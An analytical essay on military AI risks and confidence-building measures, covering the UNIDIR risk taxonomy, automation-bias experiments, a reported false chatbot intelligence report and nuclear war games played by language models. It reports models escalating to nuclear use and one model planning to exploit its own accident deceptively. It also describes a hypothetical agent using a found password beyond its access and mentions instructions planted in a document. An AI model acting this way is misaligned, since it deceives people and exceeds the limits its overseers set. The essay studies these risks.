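Soldiers may be less likely than the public to follow an algorithm's wrong advice. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to identify the aircraft, the cadets switched to the algorithm's wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Those shares seem to cover all rounds with AI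 advice, good or bad. When Kahn and colleagues considered only the easier rounds with bad advice, and allowed for differences in skill, sex, age and attitudes to AI, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and they conclude that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. This conclusion is open to doubt because the comparison appears to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with a person's correct first answer, so anyone who kept that answer would count as having rejected good advice. The 702 civilians had five easy rounds each, and about 45% of rounds carried AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580 easy rounds with advice. The comparison uses 1,592 rounds, about the same number. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate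 distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own judgement.

The result on automation bias is stronger but still limited. The cadets were volunteers from one course who were offered a little extra credit, and they had not yet served as officers. The civilians had answered in 2022, three years earlier. Kahn and colleagues think the comparison holds because identifying aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. They also could not test errors of omission. Encouragingly, the cadets switched nearly twice as often when they heard that an adviser had been extensively tested, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm.

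A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, came closer to real operations. They built a detailed replica of an AI system for military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. He found no evidence of automation bias, though he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

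People who are willing to approve a strike may still fail to catch a bad recommendation. If detailed explanations make people as ready to accept the software's advice as an officer's, that is an improvement only when the software is right. A reader of Schneier on Security also pointed out that the participants knew researchers were studying them. The same reader quoted the study's reference to reports that operators in Gaza approved suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds.

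Kahn and colleagues doubt those reports. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, the important choice was one of policy, and an experiment on individual judgement would miss it. Kahn and colleagues make the general point that if personnel are under standing orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the results may be bad even though no operator is biased. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, questioned more senior people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, but he studied what shapes their trust in AI.

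The experiments give good reason to doubt that trained soldiers automatically defer to software, but they provide much less evidence about how soldiers under orders to move fast treat software that has worked well for months.

### Other ways to draw the map

Puscas discusses several other ways to classify the risks, each of which would put the stray drone in a different place. In 2020 RAND, an American research organisation, divided the risks into ethical and legal, operational, and strategic. Two British research centres sorted them in 2023 by stage of an AI system's life, from design through training and testing to use and long-term spread. Puscas also mentions mapping risks by phase or level of the targeting process, and separating AI in the physical world from AI in the digital one, a distinction she draws from her interview with Andrew Lohn.

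| Map | Sorts risks by | Where the stray drone goes | What has no clear place |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIDIR | Source of the failure, then effect on states | Safety, then perhaps miscalculation or escalation | Legal and ethical harm |
| RAND | Kind of harm | Operational, then perhaps strategic | The technical cause |
| British centres | Stage of the system's life | Training and testing | A rival's reaction |
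| Targeting process | Phase or level of an attack | Finding and tracking, if it was looking for targets | Uses outside targeting, such as logistics |
| Physical or digital | Where the system acts | Physical | Digital advice that leads to a physical strike |

The British map would help a government decide who should prevent a failure, because it gives designers, testers and users their own stages. But it has no stage for rivals, who are the reason for confidence-building measures. RAND considers strategic effects, but from the American point of view, which other states may not share. Puscas's division suits diplomats better, because it lets them consider separately how to make a failure less likely and how to keep a neighbour from misreading it.

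This makes her map weaker on law and ethics. Her technology cluster does not capture a danger that Shereshevsky describes. Human analysts might identify a hundred lawful targets in a year, and an AI system fifty in a day. Armed forces have often held back partly because they could not attack everything that the law allowed. With so many more targets available, they might cause far more destruction without breaking the law, even if the software made no mistakes and its operators stayed alert. His argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether forces without such systems would destroy much less. This danger would fit in RAND's ethical and legal category.

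### Later revisions, and AI agents

UNIDIR moved closer to RAND's approach in its 2025 paper for the UN Secretary-General, which Puscas helped to write. Persi Paoli and colleagues sort the problems into technological challenges, security challenges, and legal, policy and ethical challenges. They give separate headings to data quality, the opacity of AI systems, and testing, which Puscas had treated as parts of other risks. Opacity matters to them partly because states have a duty to investigate suspected war crimes, which is difficult if nobody can reconstruct why a system recommended a target. Human–machine interaction, a full category in 2023, is now the last item on the technological list.

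States disagree about what "military" covers. Some use their armed forces for policing, border control or disaster relief, while others use them mainly for combat. An accident with border-surveillance software might therefore be a military matter in one country and a police matter in a neighbouring one. If the two had agreed to report military accidents, both could follow the agreement and still expect different accidents to be reported.

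The Secretary-General published a report in June 2025, based on 49 submissions, 31 of them from states. A similar request about autonomous weapons had drawn submissions from 73 states the year before. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), the challenges that stood out were shorter time for targeting decisions, loss of human control, malicious use, wider technological gaps between states, and miscalculation or unintended escalation. Much of this list overlaps with Puscas's global security cluster. The gap between richer and poorer states is new as a separate risk, and it concerns who has the technology more than how it fails. Loss of human control is also more prominent than in her taxonomy, where it is spread over several categories.

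Neither UNIDIR paper gives a separate category to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In 2025, Persi Paoli and colleagues still described agents as on the horizon and mentioned them in connection with "flash wars", in which two sides' systems react to each other too fast for commanders to intervene. But an agent can also go outside its instructions when no adversary is involved.

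Suppose a headquarters tells an AI agent to keep its supply records complete, and the agent, locked out of one database, uses a password it found elsewhere. Puscas's categories can cover this case. It is a specification problem because the staff stated a goal but left out a limit they took for granted. If they had given the agent too much freedom because it had worked well for months, their trust was badly calibrated. If an outsider had planted the instruction in a document the agent read, it was an attack, using a method Puscas described in 2023.

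The fit is much worse if the database belongs to another country. The headquarters would still see this as an unintended failure, but the other country would see a foreign military breaking into its computers. Puscas separates safety from cybersecurity by whether someone meant to do harm, which the other country cannot know. A taxonomy meant for confidence-building should probably have a separate category for intrusions that nobody ordered.

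## How AI could cause or widen a conflict

The failures described so far, such as a mislabelled ship or a stray drone, become international problems when a commander or a rival makes a decision because of them. The second cluster of the UNIDIR taxonomy covers this step, under miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. Puscas cautioned in 2023 that some of the worst cases had not happened and remained partly speculative. In 2026 the United States came close to one of the less dramatic cases.

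### Miscalculation

According to Puscas, miscalculation can begin with software that leaders use to understand what is happening or predict what will happen next. Researchers in Munich trained a model on public data about violence in more than 100 countries and used it to predict clashes in Burkina Faso in 2018. In July 2023 the US Army asked industry for a system that would predict enemy actions in real time. Language models can do a wider range of intelligence work, such as searching archives, summarising long texts and drafting reports. If the software is wrong or someone has tampered with it, an analyst may pass on false information in a polished format. People under stress often trust such systems more, so the error may go uncorrected until someone orders the use of force.

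An opinion article in the American military newspaper Stars and Stripes (2023) describes an early case of a false AI warning. On 23 October 2023, amid attacks on American bases in Syria and Iraq, AI alert systems warned military and political leaders that US service members had died. Checks on the ground showed that none had, and the article credits those checks with averting a possible military response.

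More is known about the 2026 case. CNN published the original story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), on 18 September. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about earlier intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format that military officials trust, and sent it out. Officials looked harder at the report only shortly before the planned operation, and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

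CNN relied on anonymous sources, and the number of sources varies by claim. The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026) reproduced the passages that give these numbers.

| Claim or question | Basis |
|---|---|
| The US military planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two sources, one of whom also described the boarding party |
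| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not find out |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product | Unclear |

Other outlets blurred these differences. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributed the account of the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* presented one source's remark about a war as a near miss with World War III. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's requests for comment.

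If CNN's sources are right, American forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a false report. A boarding could have ended in a diplomatic protest or in shooting, so it is much less certain how close this came to war. It is also unclear whether a human analyst working alone would have made the same mistake, but the story does show that the claim went through few checks on its way up. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the CNN story, one source said that such errors were not isolated. Several sources thought younger analysts were especially likely to trust AI tools without enough questioning. Defense One (2026) describes similar behavior among other users in a study from the Wharton business school. People who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on them even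 when they knew the answer was wrong.

In 2023 the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had suggested to Puscas that intelligence reports for senior leaders might need to disclose whether AI had created them. Such a label might have prompted the closer look much earlier.

The case is a problem for proposals that ask states to notify each other of AI accidents, because no machine did anything unexpected at sea. If the operation had gone ahead, China would have seen armed Americans deliberately board its ship and would not have known about the error, which happened in an office thousands of miles away.

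### Escalation

Escalation is growth in the scope or intensity of a conflict. States may escalate on purpose, to send a signal or gain something, but they may also escalate inadvertently, or by accident when somebody misuses a weapon or it malfunctions. In 1965 the strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs. Puscas cites work by Lin-Greenberg and others showing that people see some technologies as more escalatory than others even when the effects are comparable. A strike by an autonomous weapon might therefore provoke a different reaction from the same strike by a pilot.

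Military AI can act too fast for people to make the decision. In one of Puscas's scenarios, an air defence system guards a military base and responds within eight seconds of detecting a threat. The software mistakes an unusual glare on the horizon for a missile attack and starts launching interceptors. Another state's early-warning system treats the interceptors as an attack, and that state orders a counter-attack. Only the first step involves a technical fault, and nobody on either side has time to investigate the glare.

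Software can also escalate a conflict without malfunctioning, by taking a step that its instructions allow but that a commander on the spot would have avoided. Puscas notes that accidental wars have been relatively rare and that leaders in very tense moments have usually looked for a way out, but a system that responds automatically would not do this.

Nuclear weapons make both problems much more serious. Nuclear-armed states have been slow to adopt digital technology in their nuclear forces, and Puscas expected them to stay cautious about AI in nuclear command because it is vulnerable and unpredictable. She thought early warning was a more attractive use, since software could pick out unusual movements of troops or equipment in large volumes of sensor data. But the software might mistake ordinary activity for preparation for an attack, and officials might raise the alert in response. The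 American and Chinese pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control would not prevent this, because the humans would be acting on the warning.

Governments that fear their threats won't be believed may also be tempted to automate more. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they leave less to human control.

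AI can destabilize nuclear deterrence without being used in nuclear weapons. By improving remote sensing and the precision of conventional weapons, it could help one state find and destroy another's nuclear forces. A state that doubts it could still retaliate after such an attack may loosen its rules for using nuclear weapons, even if its rival doesn't have these capabilities. Puscas, drawing on her interview with Andrew Lohn, warns that adversaries may overestimate how far the other side's AI has advanced.

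Disinformation influences the people who make these decisions. During a nuclear crisis, a state might use fake video or audio to stir up public debate in a rival country and pressure its leaders. Intelligence services also read public sources, so false material meant for the public can end up in secret assessments. The chatbot in the ship case drew on public sources too, but the known error there came from the chatbot itself.

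### Language models in simulated crises

Horowitz and Scharre suggested in 2021 that AI systems could be "perfect strategic agents", because they would respond automatically and without human biases such as loss aversion. However, according to Payne, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared how language models and national security experts handled an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to the framing of the scenario, and failed to allow for meaningful differences between opponents.

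Payne thought these tests were too short for reputations to form, so he built a longer one. In 21 games, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. One country had better technology, while the other had a larger army and a leader inclined to take risks. Twelve games had a deadline, and the other nine could run to 40 turns.

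On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended move and then chose their actual move, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them only as verbal descriptions. Nuclear-level moves carried a 5–15% chance of an accident, in which the program replaced the chosen move with one up to three steps higher on this scale. Only the side that had the accident knew the move was accidental.

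In all but one of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was much rarer.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it at least threatened a strategic strike | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
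| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less severe choice, although some of Payne's footnotes describe these outcomes as deliberate. After a nuclear-level move, opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model used any of the eight options that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other two models when there was no deadline, but it won 75% of the games that had one. Deadlines also raised the median of its highest move per game from 175 to 900, on a scale where all-out war is 1,000. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, and in two games Gemini cited that reputation just before GPT-5.2 struck.

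Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and models sometimes tried to take advantage of their own. After one unintended move, Gemini reasoned that the other side probably now thought it more reckless than it was, and decided to use that impression to secure its gains. A government that reasoned this way would be reluctant to report an accident through a hotline.

The rules of the game explain some of these results. On each turn, the side that made the more escalatory move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but conceding brought little benefit under the rules. The models could see the outcomes of earlier turns, so they could have worked this out. Payne concludes that the games support Kahn's view that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage, but this is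 partly circular because the rules rewarded escalation. The scoring may also explain why the models left the concession options unused, which Payne finds puzzling. It cannot explain everything, since GPT-5.2 held back for long stretches even though this put it at a disadvantage. When it played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing territory.

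Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings. He also cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario containing it. No people played the same game for comparison, and the companies have since released newer models.

Games like these cannot show how likely a real crisis is to turn nuclear, because the players had no population to lose and no generals who might refuse an order. The experiments with West Point cadets and Israeli personnel cannot show this either, because they tested single judgements about aircraft and targets. Payne himself writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. In the ship case, the software supplied false information and people decided what to do about it.

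The sensitivity to framing probably does carry over. A planning staff that asks a model for options might receive cautious advice when its question mentions no deadline and aggressive advice when it mentions one, without noticing that the deadline made the difference. Armed forces can test their systems for this well before a crisis.

### Proliferation

Puscas warns that AI could make some weapons easier to obtain. AI tools can reduce the hands-on knowledge needed for work in biology and chemistry, and drug-discovery software could also help someone find poisons. Language models may help people write malicious code, although developers train them to refuse. The models have improved a great deal since she wrote, which makes these concerns more pressing.

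Autonomous weapons spread in part because anyone who has the software can adapt it to a new purpose at little cost. Uncrewed vehicles are also relatively cheap, partly because they can do without defensive systems, and simple autonomy is not very difficult to achieve. Puscas cites a catalogue of 24 loitering munitions, drones that can hover over an area while they locate a target, as evidence that their makers keep developing autonomous functions. Some of those functions are not yet in use, but a military under pressure in wartime might switch them on.

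Proliferation leads to war between states less directly than a false warning does. Suppose an armed group attacks a government's oil depot with self-guided drones. The drones resemble a type that a neighbouring country uses, and they have no radio link that could be traced to an operator. The government may well blame the neighbour. More generally, Puscas argues that states are more likely to misjudge what is happening when more actors hold such weapons and the rules of engagement are not always clear. The armed group would not join a confidence-building agreement, but the neighbour could still use one to show that its own drones were elsewhere.

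### Competition as a multiplier

Competition between states makes all of these problems worse. Puscas calls AI a possible risk multiplier, particularly when governments develop it amid intense rivalry and treat it as an urgent matter of national security. She thinks talk of a global race could speed up the adoption of AI, even in nuclear forces. A defence ministry that expects its rival to field a system next year has a reason to field its own this year, and cutting back on testing is an obvious way to save time.

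Recent American policy emphasizes speed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an AI Acceleration Strategy, which aims to give AI tools to about three million military and civilian staff. He promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", Ynetnews reports. One argument for moving quickly is that the United States might otherwise fall behind China. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, and that no single standard governs how they verify the output. Some older intelligence officials, including supporters of military AI, said that it had put pressure on analysts to produce and share reports faster, according to Știrile ProTV. This does not prove that the strategy caused the error about the ship, especially as it is unclear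 which tool the analyst used.

A hypothetical example shows how much haste could matter. Suppose an intelligence service issues 1,000 reports a month, one of which contains a grave error, and reviewers catch 90% of such errors. One gets through about every ten months. If AI lets the service issue 5,000 reports a month with the same error rate, and reviewers catch only half of the errors because they have less time for each report, two or three get through every month. That is roughly 25 times as many as before, although the software is as accurate as the analysts were.

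### How AI could steady a crisis

AI could also make some crises less dangerous, probably most of all through better warning. Software that compared readings from many kinds of sensor might have dismissed the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Puscas accepts that AI could make early warning faster and more precise, and cites a 2022 study in which a neural network improved the detection of targets in radar signals. Leaders who trust their warning systems have less reason to raise the alert level over a doubtful signal. But nobody has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack to train such software on, so its designers have to rely on tests and simulations, which makes brittleness a particular worry.

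AI might also help people who are exhausted or frightened. Software does not tire, and the crew of the USS Vincennes would have done better to trust their ship's software. Some of Payne's games show that a language model can produce calming advice, which might help a frightened leader. In one, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for plans to strike first, and it de-escalated. But in another game Claude described an equally dangerous spiral and then escalated massively, arguing that backing down would show weakness. GPT-5.2's play under deadlines suggests that time pressure can distort a model's advice as well as a person's.

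Payne suggests that fear, which influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis, may be part of what has kept leaders from using nuclear weapons since 1945. Language models do not feel fear, so if Payne is right, using them as advisers could weaken that restraint.

Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think before they act. In the ship case, a closer look at the report was enough to expose the error. A military that used the hours it saved for such checks would be safer than one that acted sooner.

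Civilian deaths can also escalate a conflict, because a massacre can make it much harder for a government to hold back. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) reports that in the war with Iran, AI tools including Anthropic's Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for American commanders. An American missile then hit an Iranian elementary school, and more than 150 people died. Critics suspected AI, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reported that the military had used AI to pick thousands of targets and had missed a note identifying one of them as a school.

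Both accounts may be true, since people can fail to check a list that software helped to draw up. Neither is evidence that AI protected civilians in this war, but they suggest that AI could be good at comparing every target with all available records of schools and hospitals before anyone approves a strike. It is unclear whether US Central Command did an optional extra review of its targets before the strikes. People could skip an optional software check just as easily.

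## Should risks be mapped before measures are designed?

UNIDIR classified the risks before consulting governments about measures. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (2023) instead relied on existing work on the risks and went straight to practical measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. It came out of a meeting held by OpenAI and a research group at Berkeley.

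A government that designs measures before mapping the risks may reassure its neighbour about the wrong danger, but if it waits for the mapping, it may enter a crisis with no measure in place.

### UNIDIR's argument

Puscas argued in 2022 that technical communities study the weaknesses of AI separately, so policymakers lack an overall picture of how the problems connect. The false report about the Chinese ship supports her argument, because it combined a software error with misplaced trust and late checking. A language model expert and a psychologist would each have studied only part of what went wrong.

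She also holds that states need common words for the risks before they can manage them. In 2023 Puscas named technical understanding and "a shared lexicon" as the first step. Diplomacy on cybersecurity partly supports this view. Horowitz and Scharre attribute the weak norms in that field partly to missing definitions and partly to governments that wanted to avoid limits. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, adds that governments can lie about their intentions more easily when no rules give others the words to accuse them.

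CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by Thomas Shugart, proposes measures for drones and crewless ships without first mapping the risks of AI in general. Yet Shugart concedes that negotiations are especially hard when the parties do not share an understanding of what might cause a conflict, which supports mapping the risks first.

The next step in the argument, that a shared vocabulary will show where interests overlap, is the weakest. Two governments may agree on what counts as an attack on an AI system while both intend to carry out such attacks. Learning that they disagree is useful, but it does not give them a confidence-building measure.

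Puscas concludes that risks should be mapped before measures are designed, and that the map should not settle in advance which risks or uses states discuss. This probably makes the map easier for governments to accept, but it leaves diplomats with six categories and no obvious place to start. No map can be entirely neutral, either. CNAS notes that whoever frames a problem first has an advantage because others find it hard to change that framing, and gives this as a reason for Washington to act before its rivals. If that is right, governments have good reason to prefer a map from a UN institute to one from a competitor.

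All of this shows that a map of the risks is useful, but it needs to come first only if the mistakes it prevents would do more harm than the delay it causes.

### The stray drone, step by step

UNIDIR's framing paper describes a case in which a drone enters a neighbour's airspace at a tense moment. If the guidance software had misread the mountains below, Puscas would ask why the system failed, and then what the failure led to.

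**The other side's beliefs.** The neighbour's officers see a track on a radar screen, which shows them nothing about the software. *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, warns that the signal one side intends with a drone may differ from the one the other side reads. Here the owner intended no signal, but officers who expect an attack may well read one.

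To stay calm, the officers would need to know that nobody ordered the crossing, where the drone is heading, whether it is armed, and whether its owner will retaliate if they bring it down. They would not need to know what went wrong in the software.

Researchers have suggested several measures that might help. Markings could show that a drone flies itself, but they would not explain why it is on the wrong side of the border. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand may be at least as dangerous as no signal. Shugart wants states to have a way to signal that they have lost control of a drone, which the two neighbours could do with a notice over a direct military line.

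The content of the notice matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the officers put the chance that the crossing is deliberate at 40%. They expect the owner to send a notice after 90% of real accidents and a false one after 60% of deliberate crossings, since a telephone call is easy to make. A notice then lowers their estimate only to about 31%. Suppose instead that the notice must also give the drone's course and consent to the neighbour bringing it down. An owner who had sent the drone to spy would rarely agree to that, say 10% of the time. If owners still sent the notice after 90% of accidents, it would lower the estimate to about 7%.

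However, a missing notice becomes more alarming under this stricter arrangement. It raises the estimate from 40% to about 86%, and one accident in ten would produce no notice.

Here the technical cause starts to matter. If the software has mistaken one valley for another, or an outsider has tampered with it, it may still show the drone on its own side of the border, so the owner may not know there is anything to report. The neighbour's radar operators would then be the first to know, so the agreement should let them ask about the drone and require the owner to answer quickly. A negotiator who had thought only of broken radio links, which an owner notices at once, might have left out this provision.

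**The five-question test.** The neighbours can now put the measure through the space experts' questions.

| | Carrying it out | Showing that it was done |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The duty officer of the air force that owns the drone | The neighbour's duty officer and radar operators |
| What | Report position, course, height and weapons, and consent to the neighbour bringing the drone down | A report arrived, and it matched the radar track |
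| Why | The neighbour can hold back while it checks | A record of accurate reports makes the next one easier to believe |
| When | As soon as the owner notices, or within five minutes of a question | During the flight, and again at a yearly review |
| How | In an agreed format over a line that both sides test daily | By comparing message logs with radar records |

Most of the right-hand column holds up, because the notice deals mainly with position and motion, which CNAS says rivals can verify. But nobody can confirm during the flight that the crossing was an accident. A yearly review would help a little, because repeated "accidents" near the same radar station would look suspicious.

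The example supports a modest version of UNIDIR's claim. Knowing the possible causes improved the measure, but the negotiators did not need a taxonomy of all AI risks to learn them. They could have asked an engineer to list the ways a drone might cross a border by mistake.

### Objections and replies

**States agreed on measures for space without defining a space weapon.** Participants in UNIDIR's 2024 workshop cited this precedent in response to a worry that AI also lacks an agreed definition. According to Puscas, they also noted that states did not have to wait until they had fully militarised space to agree on those measures. Perhaps states could also agree on norms for military AI before mapping its risks.

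The reply is that states could promise to announce risky manoeuvres in space because other countries can track a satellite, whatever they call it. Other countries cannot track a decision-support system inside a headquarters, so a notice about one would mean little unless both sides used the same words for it.

The objection is stronger against defining AI before doing anything else. Horowitz calls the definition a moving target, since people tend to use "AI" for whatever computers cannot yet do. Scholars once thought that a computer able to beat people at chess would be intelligent, but when one did, people came to see it as ordinary programming. He recommends being as specific as possible and working with particular uses. UNIDIR's taxonomy can withstand this criticism because it lists ways in which systems fail, which does not require settling what counts as AI.

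The 1972 naval agreement was a response to particular dangerous encounters at sea. American and Soviet officers restricted mock attacks and close manoeuvres without first surveying every risk of naval technology. A defender of mapping can reply that they had little need to. The agreement relied on long-established rules for avoiding collisions, so the two navies already agreed on what behaviour at sea was dangerous.

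The reply is not very convincing for drones at sea and in the air, because the same rules can be extended to them. The obstacles there are often gaps in existing texts. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, Founders Pledge's account of a 2023 workshop that the charity helped to fund, gives an example. A 2014 US–China memorandum defines a military vessel by reference to other documents, in a way that seems to leave out crewless ships. The workshop's draft paper identified this gap through a clause-by-clause reading of the agreements, and a map of AI risks would not have helped. The case for mapping is much stronger for software that drafts intelligence reports, because there is no established practice comparable to seamanship to borrow from.

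Delegates at UNIDIR's workshop said that talks start more easily from a specific use of military AI, and the CNAS project followed the same approach. Its organisers covered all uncrewed systems, whether remotely piloted or autonomous, because an adversary cannot tell the difference from a distance. UNIDIR's taxonomy, by contrast, sorts failures by cause, which rivals usually cannot see.

Other delegates replied that discussions in small groups would produce local understandings of risk that nobody could later widen. One called widening them "impossible", which seems too strong, since the American risk reduction centre began with Moscow alone and later took on many other partners. A better objection is that a narrow start can miss risks outside its scope. An agreement on drones in the South China Sea, for example, would have done nothing about the false report on the Chinese ship. The Founders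 Pledge account of the workshop concludes that the various AI risks are linked and should not be treated separately.

The dispute is about what should come before specific measures, which UNIDIR does not oppose. In 2022, Puscas listed such measures, including limits on AI in nuclear operations, among the options for states.

AI changes faster than maps of its risks. In 2023 Puscas acknowledged that the range of risks can evolve and that the boundaries between categories are not always clear. AI agents already blur her distinction between safety and cybersecurity.

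Rules for particular technologies can become just as outdated. Horowitz and Scharre recall that early in the twentieth century governments sometimes foresaw the dangers of new weapons correctly but wrote rules that did not suit the forms those weapons took. Older laws on capturing ships did not suit submarines, which could not follow them without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, so navies abandoned those laws.

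Broad risk categories such as tampering or misplaced trust will probably stay useful longer than rules for a particular machine. Measures about visible behaviour may last longest, since a notice about a stray drone would work much the same way whatever software the drone ran. This is a reason for states to draw up a short map of risks and revise it often rather than spend years on a detailed one.

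**Talk of risk can put off states that want the benefits.** Some delegates told UNIDIR that discussions of CBMs might overemphasise risks and neglect AI's benefits. They mentioned better battlefield awareness, possible protection for civilians, and the UN's development goals. A government that has hardly begun to use AI may suspect that a long list of dangers will be used as a reason to deny it the technology.

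This is mostly an objection to a one-sided map, since the same delegates accepted that talks should address specific risks, such as malicious use. Puscas quotes the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which advises weighing the risks of using AI against the risks of not using it. Her taxonomy leaves out the risks of not using it. A revised map could record that better sensors might prevent a false alarm as well as cause one.

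A government that wanted no measures could delay them by supporting mapping indefinitely, while appearing cooperative. Puscas completed UNIDIR's map only about ten months after she announced the project, but she was working alone with interviews and literature. A map that governments had to negotiate would take far longer. As a rough comparison, the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, reported on a scoping exercise for autonomous ships in 2021. In early 2024, according to CNAS, it planned voluntary guidance for 2025 and binding rules for 2028.

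There is no clear case of states using a map of AI risks to stall. The nearest evidence is the slow talks on space, where governments stalled over how to carry measures out rather than over mapping risks. Mapping is therefore one of several stages at which a reluctant state can delay. A fixed deadline for mapping would help, as would letting urgent measures go ahead in the meantime.

### Starting small, and mapping together

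Stacking, in which states begin with a limited measure and add others as trust grows, avoids much of the dispute. Puscas takes this approach from Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney. The two neighbours might start with the notice about stray drones. If both kept to it for a year or two, they could add advance notice of flights, and later a strip of land over which neither flew armed drones. They would not need a full map of the risks to begin, though one could help them choose what to add.

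Puscas reports that stacking works only if the early steps build trust, and they may not. CNAS observes that negotiating an agreement can use up trust, and that a breach of one measure can weaken compliance with the rest. India and China had several agreements on their Himalayan border, which may have limited the deadly clashes that began in 2020 to fists and clubs. But cooperation has since broken down, and both sides now regularly break the agreements. Shugart reports that China tends to treat trust as a precondition for verification, while Western governments more often expect CBMs to create it. So when a Western negotiator offers a small first step to build trust, Beijing may regard it as premature.

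Another compromise is to treat mapping the risks as a confidence-building measure in itself. UNIDIR's specialists reported that states saw taking part in the UN's cyber talks this way, and many delegations say the same about the talks on autonomous weapons. Horowitz and colleagues favoured dialogue because it would help states learn faster about military AI, and mapping might work for the same reason. Delegates at UNIDIR's workshop said that states would have to be open about how they see the risks before they could reach a definition that was "the same for everyone".

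UNIDIR's taxonomy is not an example of joint mapping, because one researcher drew it up and states discussed it afterwards. Another danger is that any meeting will be counted as a success. To pass the space experts' test, joint mapping would have to produce something that others could confirm. Governments could, for example, each receive the same dozen invented incidents, including a stray drone, a hacked targeting system and a false intelligence report. For each incident, they would write down what they would call it, whom they would tell and what they would expect to hear from the other side. The answers would show where their vocabularies differ in specific cases, which delegates find easier to discuss. Puscas made a similar recommendation in 2024, suggesting exercises built on concrete scenarios to clarify states' positions. This exercise seems the most promising option, since it would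 take only weeks and would not hold up a hotline or a notice that two states were ready to adopt.

### What each side would have to show

Nobody has tested these approaches against one another, and the historical evidence for each has an obvious weakness.

| Approach | What its supporters would have to show | Nearest evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map first | Measures based on a map are better by more than the delay costs | Cyber norms suffered from missing definitions | Some governments did not want the norms anyway |
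| Begin with one use | A narrow measure can spread to other uses and other states | The 1972 naval agreement and the risk reduction centres | Both dealt with things that rivals could observe or count |
| Stack | Keeping to one measure makes states readier for the next | European measures grew stricter from 1975 to 1990 | The Cold War was ending at the same time |
| Map together | Governments' accounts of the same incident converge, or officers act differently | States say that the cyber talks were useful in themselves | Participants are judging their own work |

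An exercise could test part of this at little cost. According to Founders Pledge, participants at the CNAS workshop played out a crisis set in the South China Sea in 2030, with different groups assuming that different measures were already in place. Organisers could give one team UNIDIR's taxonomy and another a single detailed scenario, ask both to design measures, and then test both sets in a crisis that neither team had seen. If the team with the taxonomy did no better, the case for mapping first would look much weaker.

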